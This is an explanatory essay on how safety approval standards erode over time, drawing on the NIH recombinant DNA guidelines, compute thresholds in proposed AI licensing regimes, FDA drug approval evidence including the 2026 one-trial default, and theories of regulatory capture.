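# How Safety Approval Standards for Powerful Technologies Erode over Time

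## What is a safety approval standard, and when has it eroded?

A safety approval standard is what an applicant must show, and to whom, before it may sell a product or begin an activity. Governments apply such standards to new medicines, airliners, nuclear power stations and rocket launches, and in recent years researchers and legislators have proposed them for the most capable AI systems. The standard, or bar, is part of a licensing regime, which is the law, authority and procedures that forbid an activity until the authority approves it. An examiner judges the applicant's evidence. The bar can rise or fall over the years, and it sometimes falls even though nobody has decided to lower it.

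### Approval before use

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to model AI regulation on aircraft certification, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The burden of proof is therefore on the firm. If its evidence is thin, the regulator withholds approval and does not have to prove that the product is dangerous.

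The main alternative to prior approval is to let products on to the market freely and punish whoever causes harm. Until 1938 American law required honest labels on medicines but no proof that they were safe. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped a new liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after its laboratory had checked only the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The first toxicity test came a month later, after doctors in Oklahoma had reported deaths. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

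Punishment after the fact lets harmless products reach people sooner and doesn't require officials to predict harm. It works best when harm appears quickly and it is obvious who caused it. Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?* says the threat of a ruined reputation may not be enough when harms appear after a long lag or are hard to trace. Some products are also hard to withdraw. The physician Emilia Javorsky points out in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that companies can't recall software the way they can recall a drug.

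### The five parts of the bar

A safety approval standard has five parts, and each can weaken while the other four stay the same.

One part of a safety approval standard is the written criterion for what counts as safe enough. In January 1980, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, lowered the physical containment it required for some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, records the change.

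A standard also includes the evidence the examiner demands to show that the criterion is met. Since 1962, American law has required well-controlled studies showing that a new drug is safe and that it works, but the number of trials behind a typical approval has fallen since the 1990s.

An approval standard also includes the judgement of the examiner who weighs the evidence. When the application for thalidomide reached Frances Kelsey at the FDA in 1960, the drug was already on sale in dozens of countries. Kelsey, in her first month on the job, found the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve it. The American licensee visited her dozens of times, Javorsky recounts, and her own colleagues called her unreasonable. Reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe in 1961. A more pliable examiner could have approved the same application under the same law.

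The range of things that need approval can shrink too. In July 1981 the NIH exempted research with K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, from its recombinant DNA guidelines. About 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used that strain.

The last part of a standard is the staff and powers needed to enforce the rest. In April 1981 the biologists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore proposed making the same guidelines voluntary and removing all penalties for ignoring them. The NIH's advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

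The separation matters because only some of these changes alter the law. Someone reading the statutes will notice a new criterion or exemption, but not a more lenient examiner or an inspectorate that has lost half its staff. An official can therefore say truthfully that the rules have not changed even when the standard has fallen a long way.

### Erosion and legitimate loosening

A safety approval standard erodes when the authority accepts more risk without new evidence to justify it or an open decision to do so. A shorter rulebook does not by itself amount to erosion, because it may not raise the accepted risk.

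When new evidence shows that an activity is less dangerous than the examiner believed, the authority can relax its requirements without running more risk than it originally meant to. An authority can also decide openly to accept more risk. A legislature might vote, for example, to let dying patients take drugs that have passed only early trials. The public then knows that the risk has risen and who is responsible. Strict requirements have drawbacks too. Javorsky, who wants an FDA for AI, also reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and she counts regulators' falling tolerance for risk among the main causes.

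The distinction, though clear in principle, is harder to apply to real cases because the people who gather the evidence of safety often want the looser rule.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 to 1982

The NIH guidelines are a good test of the definition because evidence and pressure both favored relaxing them at the same time. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, fearing that an altered bacterium might make toxins, resist antibiotics or carry cancer viruses. A conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 recommended matching precautions to the supposed risk of each experiment, and the NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, took that approach. They prohibited some experiments and set containment levels for others. At first they were mandatory only for NIH-funded research, though other federal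 agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and reduced containment for more. By the summer of 1981 the guidelines no longer covered most gene-splicing research.

One reading is that the rules were relaxed because the fear behind them was mistaken. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the rules clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. In January 1978, virologists from the United States and Europe met at Ascot in England and concluded that cloning viral DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and in most cases less risky. In an experiment run by the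 European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, to bacterial DNA and found that none of the combinations was as infective as the viral DNA alone.

The other reading is that pressure came first. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, use EMBO's papers to show that its committee conceived the risk experiments partly as a way to reduce regulation. In February 1976, before there were any results, the committee regarded the coming American rules as "the upper limit of stringency necessary". At an NIH hearing in December 1977, its secretary, John Tooze, argued that the American rules were too strict, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that the United States still barred. Money was also at stake. Johnson notes that in June 1980 the Supreme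 Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent engineered organisms.

Some participants had worried about conflicts of interest from the start. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned at a public hearing in 1976 that people might think the researchers advising on the rules had a stake in them. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, the historian Susan Wright (2016) traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. She argues that much scientific uncertainty remained throughout the period, so the evidence alone cannot explain the policy.

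By the definition above, most of this was legitimate loosening, because there was new evidence and the process was unusually open. The NIH published its proposals and held hearings, and Fredrickson describes his staff working through testimony and 170 letters. From December 1978, the rules required at least 30 days' public notice of any further change. Motives are not part of the definition, and a scientist who wants a looser rule can still be right about the risk.

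Two features of the case are more troubling. The Ascot meeting supplied much of the argument on viruses, but its participants were selected virologists, and the organisers did not officially invite Britain's advisory group, which included representatives of laboratory workers and the public. Cassata and de Chadarevian also report that the guidelines of December 1978 suggested moving the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. EMBO's committee could not cite the finished polyoma results until February 1980, more than a year later. Once the burden has moved, the rules can be loosened further without new evidence of safety, as long as there is no evidence of danger. Moving the burden comes closest to erosion, though the NIH did it in public.

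After twenty years and millions of experiments, nobody had documented any harm to public health from the technique. That record strongly suggests that the 1976 rules were too strict, but we can't use it to judge how much officials were entitled to assume in 1978.

### Policy drift

A safety standard can also weaken when its wording stays the same but the world it governs changes. This is called policy drift, and an example from rules for AI can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

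Suppose a rule requires approval for any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (the individual calculations a computer performs), and some dangerous ability needs exactly that many today. Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the computing a given ability requires. If the requirement starts at C and falls by a factor of r each year, it is C/rᵗ after t years. With a threefold fall each year, the ability needs 10²⁶/3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, after two years. A developer can then build the same dangerous model with a ninth of the computing specified in the rule, without applying for approval. The accepted risk has risen without new evidence of safety and without anyone deciding to raise it, so this is a pure case of erosion. The part of the standard that has eroded is the range of things that need approval.

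Threefold a year is probably too slow. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold fall, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be sixtyfold. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) estimates about 2.5-fold a year, but that figure chiefly concerns the computing needed to run a finished model, and the rule in the example counts the computing used for training.

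| Yearly fall in the training computing needed | Where the rate comes from | Operations needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | the worked example | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 2.8 × 10²² |

Ho acknowledges that these numbers are shaky. Developers often keep their training computing secret, and the trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Some of the improvements may also save more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, the requirement would fall more slowly as it shrinks, and the bottom row of the table would be too pessimistic. Still, even at the low end of Ho's range, the requirement falls to a quarter in two years, less time than many legislatures need to amend a law.

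This kind of drift is easy to overlook because the regime may seem to be getting busier. The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that the biggest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. A fixed computing threshold therefore covers more of the newest models each year, even as models below it gain dangerous abilities that once required enough computing to exceed it.

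Regulators can keep lowering the threshold as the computing requirement falls, which preserves the rule's range but makes it harder to enforce. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can update its threshold without full parliamentary approval (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). A lower threshold brings smaller facilities under the rule, and inspectors have to find them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 high-end AI chips, but may miss smaller ones.

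### What an AI licensing regime would do

A licensing regime for AI would forbid developers to train or release the most capable models until an authority had examined them. The US government's current review of new models is nominally voluntary and requires less. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early statement of the idea, would limit licensing to the highest-risk systems. It considers requiring licences for release, as in other high-risk industries, and also for development, since thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use one internally without releasing it. In the process that *Certified Safe* describes, a developer planning a training run above a large computing threshold first applies for permission, describing the model and its expected abilities, and the regulator verifies the security measures. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for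 release, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. If the finished model passes, the regulator issues a document stating where and how the developer may deploy it and which safeguards must stay in place.

A stricter version combines licensing with a ban. It prohibits superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, and licenses the permitted systems case by case. Since nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists, proposals tend to use the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international regime that prohibits training above a threshold and permits some smaller or narrower runs, with monitoring to verify that chips run only approved work. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set one threshold for prohibition and a lower one above which developers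 need a licence or must accept monitoring. Such a regime must maintain both the line between banned and permitted systems and the standard a permitted system must meet. If the thresholds for prohibition and licensing are fixed amounts of computing, both will come to allow more capable systems. A system that belongs under the ban would first become one that a developer may apply to build, and some years later one that needs no application.

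## Do approval standards usually fall over time, or rise?

There are two opposed accounts of how approval standards change over time. In the first, they erode, because the public forgets the accident that inspired the rules while the industry goes on paying for them. In the second, they only rise, because each accident adds requirements and nobody ever removes them. Rules that are hard to weaken would help against erosion, but they are the wrong rules if the real problem is that requirements pile up. American drug approval is a good place to test both accounts, because the FDA releases its reviews of the drugs it approves, and researchers have used them to count the trials behind hundreds of decisions.

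### The case for the ratchet

American drug law looks a lot like a ratchet. The sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 led to a requirement that drugs be shown to be safe, and thalidomide led in 1962 to a requirement that they also be shown to work. The 1962 requirement went well beyond the scandal that prompted it, because the problem with thalidomide was its danger, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had already kept it off the American market under the old law. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 Congress let the FDA order safety studies of drugs already on sale. The agency uses that power often. In *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues (2022) counted 178 follow-up studies that the FDA required or companies promised for the 49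 new drugs of 2020, including 95 under the 2007 law.

Research ethics boards are the other favourite example. These committees, at universities and hospitals, must approve most studies on people before they begin. Congress made them compulsory for federally funded research in 1974, two years after newspapers revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe them. In 2001 a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and federal officials suspended nearly all federally funded research on people there. Critics say this frightened boards elsewhere into delaying harmless work. A project in Michigan hospitals had sharply reduced bloodstream infections by using a checklist for doctors. In 2007 the federal office that oversees the boards objected to the project because the hospitals had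 collected data without the proper ethics review, but it dropped the objection a few months later.

Believers in the ratchet attribute it to how people assign blame. When an examiner approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and can sue, while people who die waiting for a good drug seldom learn that it could have saved them. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* estimates that a second large trial typically adds two to four years to a drug's development. If the drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, a two-year delay results in 10,000 deaths. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had more than halved the flow of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. The long fall in new drugs per research dollar supports his argument, though other causes, such as the exhaustion of the easier discoveries, probably contributed.

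The estimate of lives lost to delay holds only if the drug works, which is what the trial is meant to find out. The strict version of the ratchet, in which requirements are never removed, is false. The NIH dismantled most of its recombinant DNA rules within six years. Since 2019, revised federal rules have exempted more low-risk studies from full ethics review and ended yearly review for many others. Even the American rules for nuclear power, long a standard example of the ratchet, were revised in 2026 after a change of political leadership.

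### What the approval record shows

*Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the evidence behind new drugs had changed. It covered all 273 new drugs that the FDA approved in 1995–1997, 2005–2007 and 2015–2017. These drugs had 339 indications, which are the diseases or uses for which the FDA approves a drug. The researchers identified 795 pivotal trials, meaning those that the FDA's reviewers treated as the basis for approval, and recorded how each was designed. The table covers the 293 indications with complete records.

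| Share of approved indications resting on | 1995–1997 | 2005–2007 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least two pivotal trials | 80.6% | 60.3% | 52.8% |
| single-group trials only | 4.0% | 12.7% | 17.0% |
| surrogate end points only | 39.5% | 50.8% | 45.3% |
| at least one trial of six months or longer | 25.8% | 34.9% | 46.2% |

In a single-group trial every patient gets the drug, so researchers estimate from other sources how the patients would have fared without it. A surrogate end point is a laboratory value or scan used in place of an outcome patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage instead of survival. The share of approvals based only on surrogates (the table's third row) did not change by more than chance could explain, but the share of individual trials using them rose from 48.3% to 59.3%. An approval is left out of that row if even one of its trials measured how patients feel,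 function or survive, so surrogates can become more common in trials without that share rising.

The first two rows support erosion and the last supports the ratchet. Much of the contradiction disappears when drugs approved through the FDA's special programmes are separated from the rest. These programmes speed up drugs for serious conditions, especially those without good treatments. Within them, the share of indications with at least two pivotal trials fell from 75.0% to 38.1%. For other drugs, the standard was, if anything, higher in 2017 than in 1995. Their share with at least two pivotal trials went from 82.7% to 74.4%, a change that could be due to chance, while the median number of patients in the pivotal trials behind an approval more than doubled, from 805 to 1,740.

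The share of new drugs approved on two trials fell from about 81% to 53%, mainly because the special programmes for faster approval came to accept single trials far more often. These programmes also grew from 35% to 64% of new drugs, but that growth explains little of the fall by itself. If each route had kept its two-trial rate from the 1990s, the overall share would have fallen only to about 78%.

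Even this doesn't settle whether the examiners became more lenient, because the drugs changed too. Cancer's share of indications rose from 11% to 27%, and the share for rare diseases rose from 13% to 38%. When only a few hundred people have a disease, there may not be enough patients for a second trial. In 2020, relying on a single pivotal trial was much more common for cancer drugs than for others. Mitra-Majumdar and colleagues report that 28 of that year's 49 new drugs rested on one pivotal trial. The 17 cancer drugs had 18 pivotal trials among them, so 16 must have had just one, compared with 12 of the other 32 drugs.

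The trend has continued. The research firm AgencyIQ found that 66% of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre in 2024 relied on one trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) counted every study linked to an approved drug, not just pivotal trials, and found a steady decline between 2016 and 2024.

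### The one-trial default

In February 2026 the FDA's leaders made approval based on a single main trial, previously the exception, the default. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced the change in a medical journal article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). They wrote that one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. The confirmatory evidence could include animal models, knowledge of how the drug acts, results from similar drugs and data from everyday medical practice.

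The FDA needed no new law for this, because in 1997 Congress had already allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence when it judged that sufficient. As Gibson Dunn explains, a company used to have to persuade the FDA that a second trial was unnecessary, but since the announcement the FDA has to explain why it wants one. Lawyers quoted in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* were unsure whether the agency could ignore the two-trial standard altogether.

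Prasad and Makary argue that the old norm of two pivotal trials suited a time when companies tested substances without knowing much about how they worked. Biologists can now often trace a drug's effect from its molecular target to the patient. A pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, so dropping one would save money and time. They also argue that two trials give false assurance if both compare the drug with an outdated treatment, and that reviewers will examine a trial better if it is the only one. They reject the charge that they are relaxing standards as "incorrect." The FDA would still ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism was vague or the first trial had defects.

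Some of the sharpest objections were about procedure. According to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and what data supported the decision. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the agency's cancer work, said the policy and the way the agency announced it were among his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, was less critical. He found the other factors Prasad and Makary wanted to weigh reasonable and noted that over half of approvals already rested on one trial with supporting evidence, but he thought a short article left too much unexplained. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, told BioSpace that even one big trial might not reveal all the benefits and risks in diseases with very many patients, such as diabetes.

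### What a second trial adds

A useless drug can pass a trial by luck, and companies commonly set the threshold for success so that the chance of this is 2.5%. If the FDA requires two independent trials, the chance of passing both falls to 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625. Out of 10,000 useless drugs, 250 would pass one trial and about 6 would pass two. Prasad and Makary give these figures themselves.

The share of approved drugs that are useless matters more to patients, and it also depends on the fraction p of drugs entering trials that work. Suppose a drug that works has a 90% chance of passing each trial and a useless one has a 2.5% chance. After one trial, the useless share of the drugs that pass is 0.025(1 − p) / [0.025(1 − p) + 0.9p]. For two trials, 0.000625 replaces 0.025 and 0.81 replaces 0.9.

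| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless share of approved drugs, one trial | Useless share of approved drugs, two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |

The second trial is almost unnecessary for drugs in the top row but essential for those in the bottom row. Prasad and Makary are in effect assuming that modern biology has moved most drugs towards the top. That may be true of a cancer drug aimed at a known mutation. It is harder to believe of drugs in psychiatry, which an analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive names among the fields likely to benefit from the new default.

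By the same arithmetic, confirmatory evidence would have to multiply the odds that a drug works by 36 to match a successful second trial, because a working drug is 36 times as likely as a useless one to succeed in that trial (0.9 / 0.025). Success in an animal experiment that 80% of working drugs and 40% of useless ones pass would only double the odds. Five independent successes of that quality would multiply them by 32, still slightly less than a second trial. Promising results from before the pivotal trial are already included in p, because they are the reason the company ran the trial, so an examiner who also treats them as confirmation counts them twice.

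A larger and stricter single trial is a better substitute. If a company sets the significance threshold at 0.000625 and enrols about 60% more patients than one ordinary trial needs, it gets the same protection against luck as two trials would give, and the same chance of success if the drug works. Califf told Al-Faruque that many of the large heart trials he had worked on essentially met the two-trial criterion in this way. But a second trial run by different doctors in different hospitals can expose a bias that a larger version of the first would repeat.

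It also puts more people on the drug, which helps to reveal side effects. In the last period Zhang and colleagues studied, the median approval was based on pivotal trials that gave 523 people the new treatment. If a side effect affects one user in 1,000, a group that size has a 41% chance of including at least one case. Doubling the group would raise the chance to 65%.

### From the announcement to the draft guidance

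In June 2026, FDA published a draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which gave the detail that Pitts and Califf had asked for. The draft is more demanding than the February article and describes two ways to win approval with one trial. In the first, the company adds strong confirmatory evidence, which FDA generally expects to come from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. In the second, early results can serve as confirmation, but the trial must be highly persuasive. It should normally measure an outcome like death or irreversible illness, and the usual 2.5% threshold may be too loose if there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work. Both routes make up for much of what the second trial supplied. However, the draft is not binding, and it allows further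 flexibility in some diseases.

Prasad and Makary have since left office, and the comment period on the draft closed on 22 September. The European Medicines Agency has not done the same. It has accepted single-trial applications since 2001 if the result is exceptionally compelling, but in September its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

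The new default was made public, but the people who introduced it deny that it accepts more risk. Since nobody has openly decided to accept more risk, the change can be defended against the charge of erosion only if new evidence justifies it. Their main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts and whose effect later showed up in national death rates. This is weak evidence, because it is a single success chosen in hindsight. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports on accelerated approval, a special programme that accepts surrogate end points. Later trials found no effectiveness for about a quarter of the cancer indications approved under the programme between 2012 and 2020. Correcting such mistakes can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011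 because it raised a hormone level, and withdrew it only in 2023, after a further trial had found no meaningful benefit.

A sound randomised trial that measures survival is much better evidence than a hormone level, so those failures are a poor guide to how the new default will perform. The accepted risk may hardly rise if the FDA holds companies to the June draft. But if reviewers settle for animal data and a plausible mechanism, it will rise a good deal, and the policy will then fit the definition of erosion.

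### Why erosion is hard to measure

Most of what people believe about falling standards comes from a biased sample, investigations of disasters. Suppose that standards have eroded at 20 of 100 regulators, and that disasters occur at half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80. Of the 18 disasters, 10 will be at regulators whose standards had eroded, so a historian who studies only disasters will find erosion in 56% of cases when the true rate is 20%. People who argue that standards ratchet upward have the opposite bias, because they collect stories of absurd delays, while studies that an ethics board approved in a week are rarely written about.

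Counting every approval in a period, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids this bias but leaves out the applications that the FDA turned down and the drugs that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal. It is also hard to judge the overall standard when approvals rest on fewer but longer trials. A longer trial can catch a benefit that fades or a harm that comes late, while a second trial guards against a chance result, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Whether standards seem to have fallen or risen therefore depends on which measure is used.

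Researchers could try to measure harm directly. Wang and colleagues note that drugs from the special programmes have more safety problems after approval than other drugs. But harm shows up years after the decision, and a regulator that watches more closely will find more of it.

### Tightening after disasters, loosening between them

A common compromise between the two accounts holds that standards tighten after a disaster and loosen in the quiet years that follow. American drug law roughly fits this pattern. The laws of 1938, 1962 and 2007 each followed a scandal, and most of the loosening came between 1962 and 2007: incentives for rare-disease drugs in 1983, a fast track in 1988, accelerated approval in 1992 and the law allowing approval based on a single trial in 1997. Companies also began paying fees for drug review in 1992, in return for review deadlines.

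But tens of thousands of Americans were dying of AIDS in those years, and in October 1988 activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The FDA introduced accelerated approval partly in response. That loosening also followed a disaster, but the visible victims were people waiting for a drug. Standards seem to shift to avoid whichever kind of mistake has recently had visible victims. For most technologies, that mistake is approving something dangerous, because few people know that they are waiting for a safer reactor or a better aeroplane.

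Congress made each of the major tightenings in a single act that applied to every new drug, whereas standards loosened mostly through exceptions. Each exception had a good justification, such as dying patients, rare diseases or a lack of alternatives. None of the laws that created the exceptions specified what share of drugs could use them. By 2015–2017, nearly two-thirds of new drugs went through a special programme, although neither Congress nor the FDA had ever decided that most of them should.

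## How do regulated companies come to shape the body that licenses them?

In 1992, a US law introduced fees and deadlines to drug review. Drug companies agreed to pay the FDA so that it could hire more reviewers, and in return companies and patients' groups could expect quicker decisions. Arrangements like this can lead to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Capture is easier to allege than to prove, because a regulator that does its job well also talks to companies constantly, hires people who understand their products and sometimes agrees with them.

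### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which he estimated cost the public at least $5 billion a year. That was $25 for each of about 200 million people, too little to make anyone study oil policy or change their vote. The oil companies that gained were few enough to organise, and each had a great deal at stake. Stigler wrote that a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to help elect someone more willing to grant them.

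Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways but were much less of a threat on long hauls. If the railways had influenced the limits, states where the average rail journey was short should have had the strictest ones. They did, even after he allowed for the quality of the roads and the number of trucks on farms. Protecting the roads can't explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

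Safety approval has the same imbalance. A company knows what a year's delay will cost it, while the people its product may injure do not yet know who they are. After a disaster, the victims and their families also have a great deal at stake and a reason to organise, which helps explain why legislatures seldom tighten standards at any other time.

### Why an agency might keep quiet

Stigler's theory is mostly about politicians. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) focuses on the agency. Its model includes a company, the agency that oversees it, and Congress. The company's costs are either low or high, and only the company knows which for certain. The agency investigates and sometimes finds out. It can show Congress its evidence or pretend to have found nothing, but it can't forge evidence. If costs are low and the agency stays silent, Congress has to allow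 for the chance that they are high, and the company keeps the extra money.

The company will therefore pay the agency for silence, up to the amount G that silence is worth to it. Because bribes risk prosecution and an official may value an expensive dinner at less than it cost, each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the company 1 + λ dollars. The agency can therefore gain at most G/(1 + λ) by hiding the truth. If silence is worth $10 million to the company and λ is 3, that is $2.5 million, and Congress has to make honesty worth at least that much to the agency. Congress can also reduce G by changing the contract so that the company profits less from what it hides. Laffont and Tirole find that Congress should do some of this, even though the company will then have less reason to cut its costs.

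The model concerns costs, but its reasoning also applies to safety if the agency's secret is a flaw in the product. An examiner who has found one can report it or call the tests inconclusive. The sums are then far larger. If a licence is worth $1 billion, the company can offer $250 million at the same λ, and no civil service pays that much for honesty. The company also needs only the examiner's silence. Laffont and Tirole conclude that an interest group has more power when it wants Congress to know less.

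### What would prove capture

Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though the idea is now closely associated with him. His followers often tried to prove capture by finding who gained from a rule and concluding that the rule existed for their sake. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so this method nearly always finds capture.

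Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could disprove it. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, because a motive is not enough, they should show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

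In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of the railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision and would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have long cited as evidence of capture, proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected it.

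They also separate capture by degree. In weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off without the rules or with a different agency. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because Stigler's followers often took any sign of capture as a reason to deregulate.

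### The ordinary channels of influence

Most lobbying is supplying information and arguments. Companies comment on draft rules, meet officials and suggest wording, and a regulator that refused to listen would write worse rules. But the public seldom sends anyone to answer them. Companies can also put pressure on officials by suing or by complaining to the members of Congress who control the agency's budget, and they can refrain from both as long as the agency is accommodating. Laffont and Tirole include refraining from criticism among the favours an industry can offer an agency.

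The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it oversees. J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense whom Laffont and Tirole quote, said that an officer who controlled contractors too firmly might damage his chances of a second career. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) explain why a company might offer an official a future job rather than a bribe. Bribes are secret, so an official can't know whether the company keeps its promises. But when the company hires a lenient examiner, all the other examiners can see that the company rewards leniency.

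Banning officials from later working in the industry, the obvious remedy, makes it harder to recruit people with rare skills. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a blanket ban is usually less efficient than a rule that allows or forbids such a job depending on what the official reported. The prospect of a job does not always make examiners lenient, because companies also hire former examiners for their knowledge of the process, and a reputation for rigour may be the best evidence of that knowledge.

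A company can gain influence over its regulator without doing it any favours, because the regulator depends on the company's expertise. The company designed the product and ran most of the tests, and its engineers may be the only people who fully understand the results. Boeing's influence on its regulator came partly from this dependence. An agency with too few experts of its own has to accept the company's choice of which questions to ask, even if the company answers them all honestly.

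The hardest form of influence to document is a shared outlook. Examiners and engineers often have the same training and spend years in the same meetings, and an examiner may adopt the companies' view of a requirement without noticing. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Investigators appointed by Japan's parliament found something close to it at the country's nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident. Carpenter and Moss accept the idea but apply the same test to it, requiring that companies set out to change how officials think. They add that cultural capture is more likely to weaken rules than to build barriers against new companies, because a whole industry can agree to argue for less regulation, while a barrier helps some companies and hurts others.

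### Review fees and deadlines

Drug companies' fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines. A company owes the fee when it applies, whatever the FDA decides, so the agency doesn't earn more by approving a drug than by refusing it. But the fees come with targets for speed. Since 1997 the FDA has had six months to review drugs it considers a priority and ten months for most others. Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and if the FDA kept missing its targets, it would put its reviewers' salaries at risk.

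In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) compared the dates of drug approvals with each drug's later safety record, including withdrawals, severe new warnings and safety alerts. Approvals clustered just before the FDA's review deadline, and the drugs approved in those last weeks had more safety problems later. The researchers suspect that the problems arise at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the warnings on the label and the plan for managing known risks, because hurried reviewers have less time to discuss them.

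An earlier study by Carpenter and two other colleagues, published in 2008, found that drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems than those that received more time, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If this were only because difficult drugs take longer to review, the most difficult ones should miss the deadline, and drugs approved afterwards should have the most problems.

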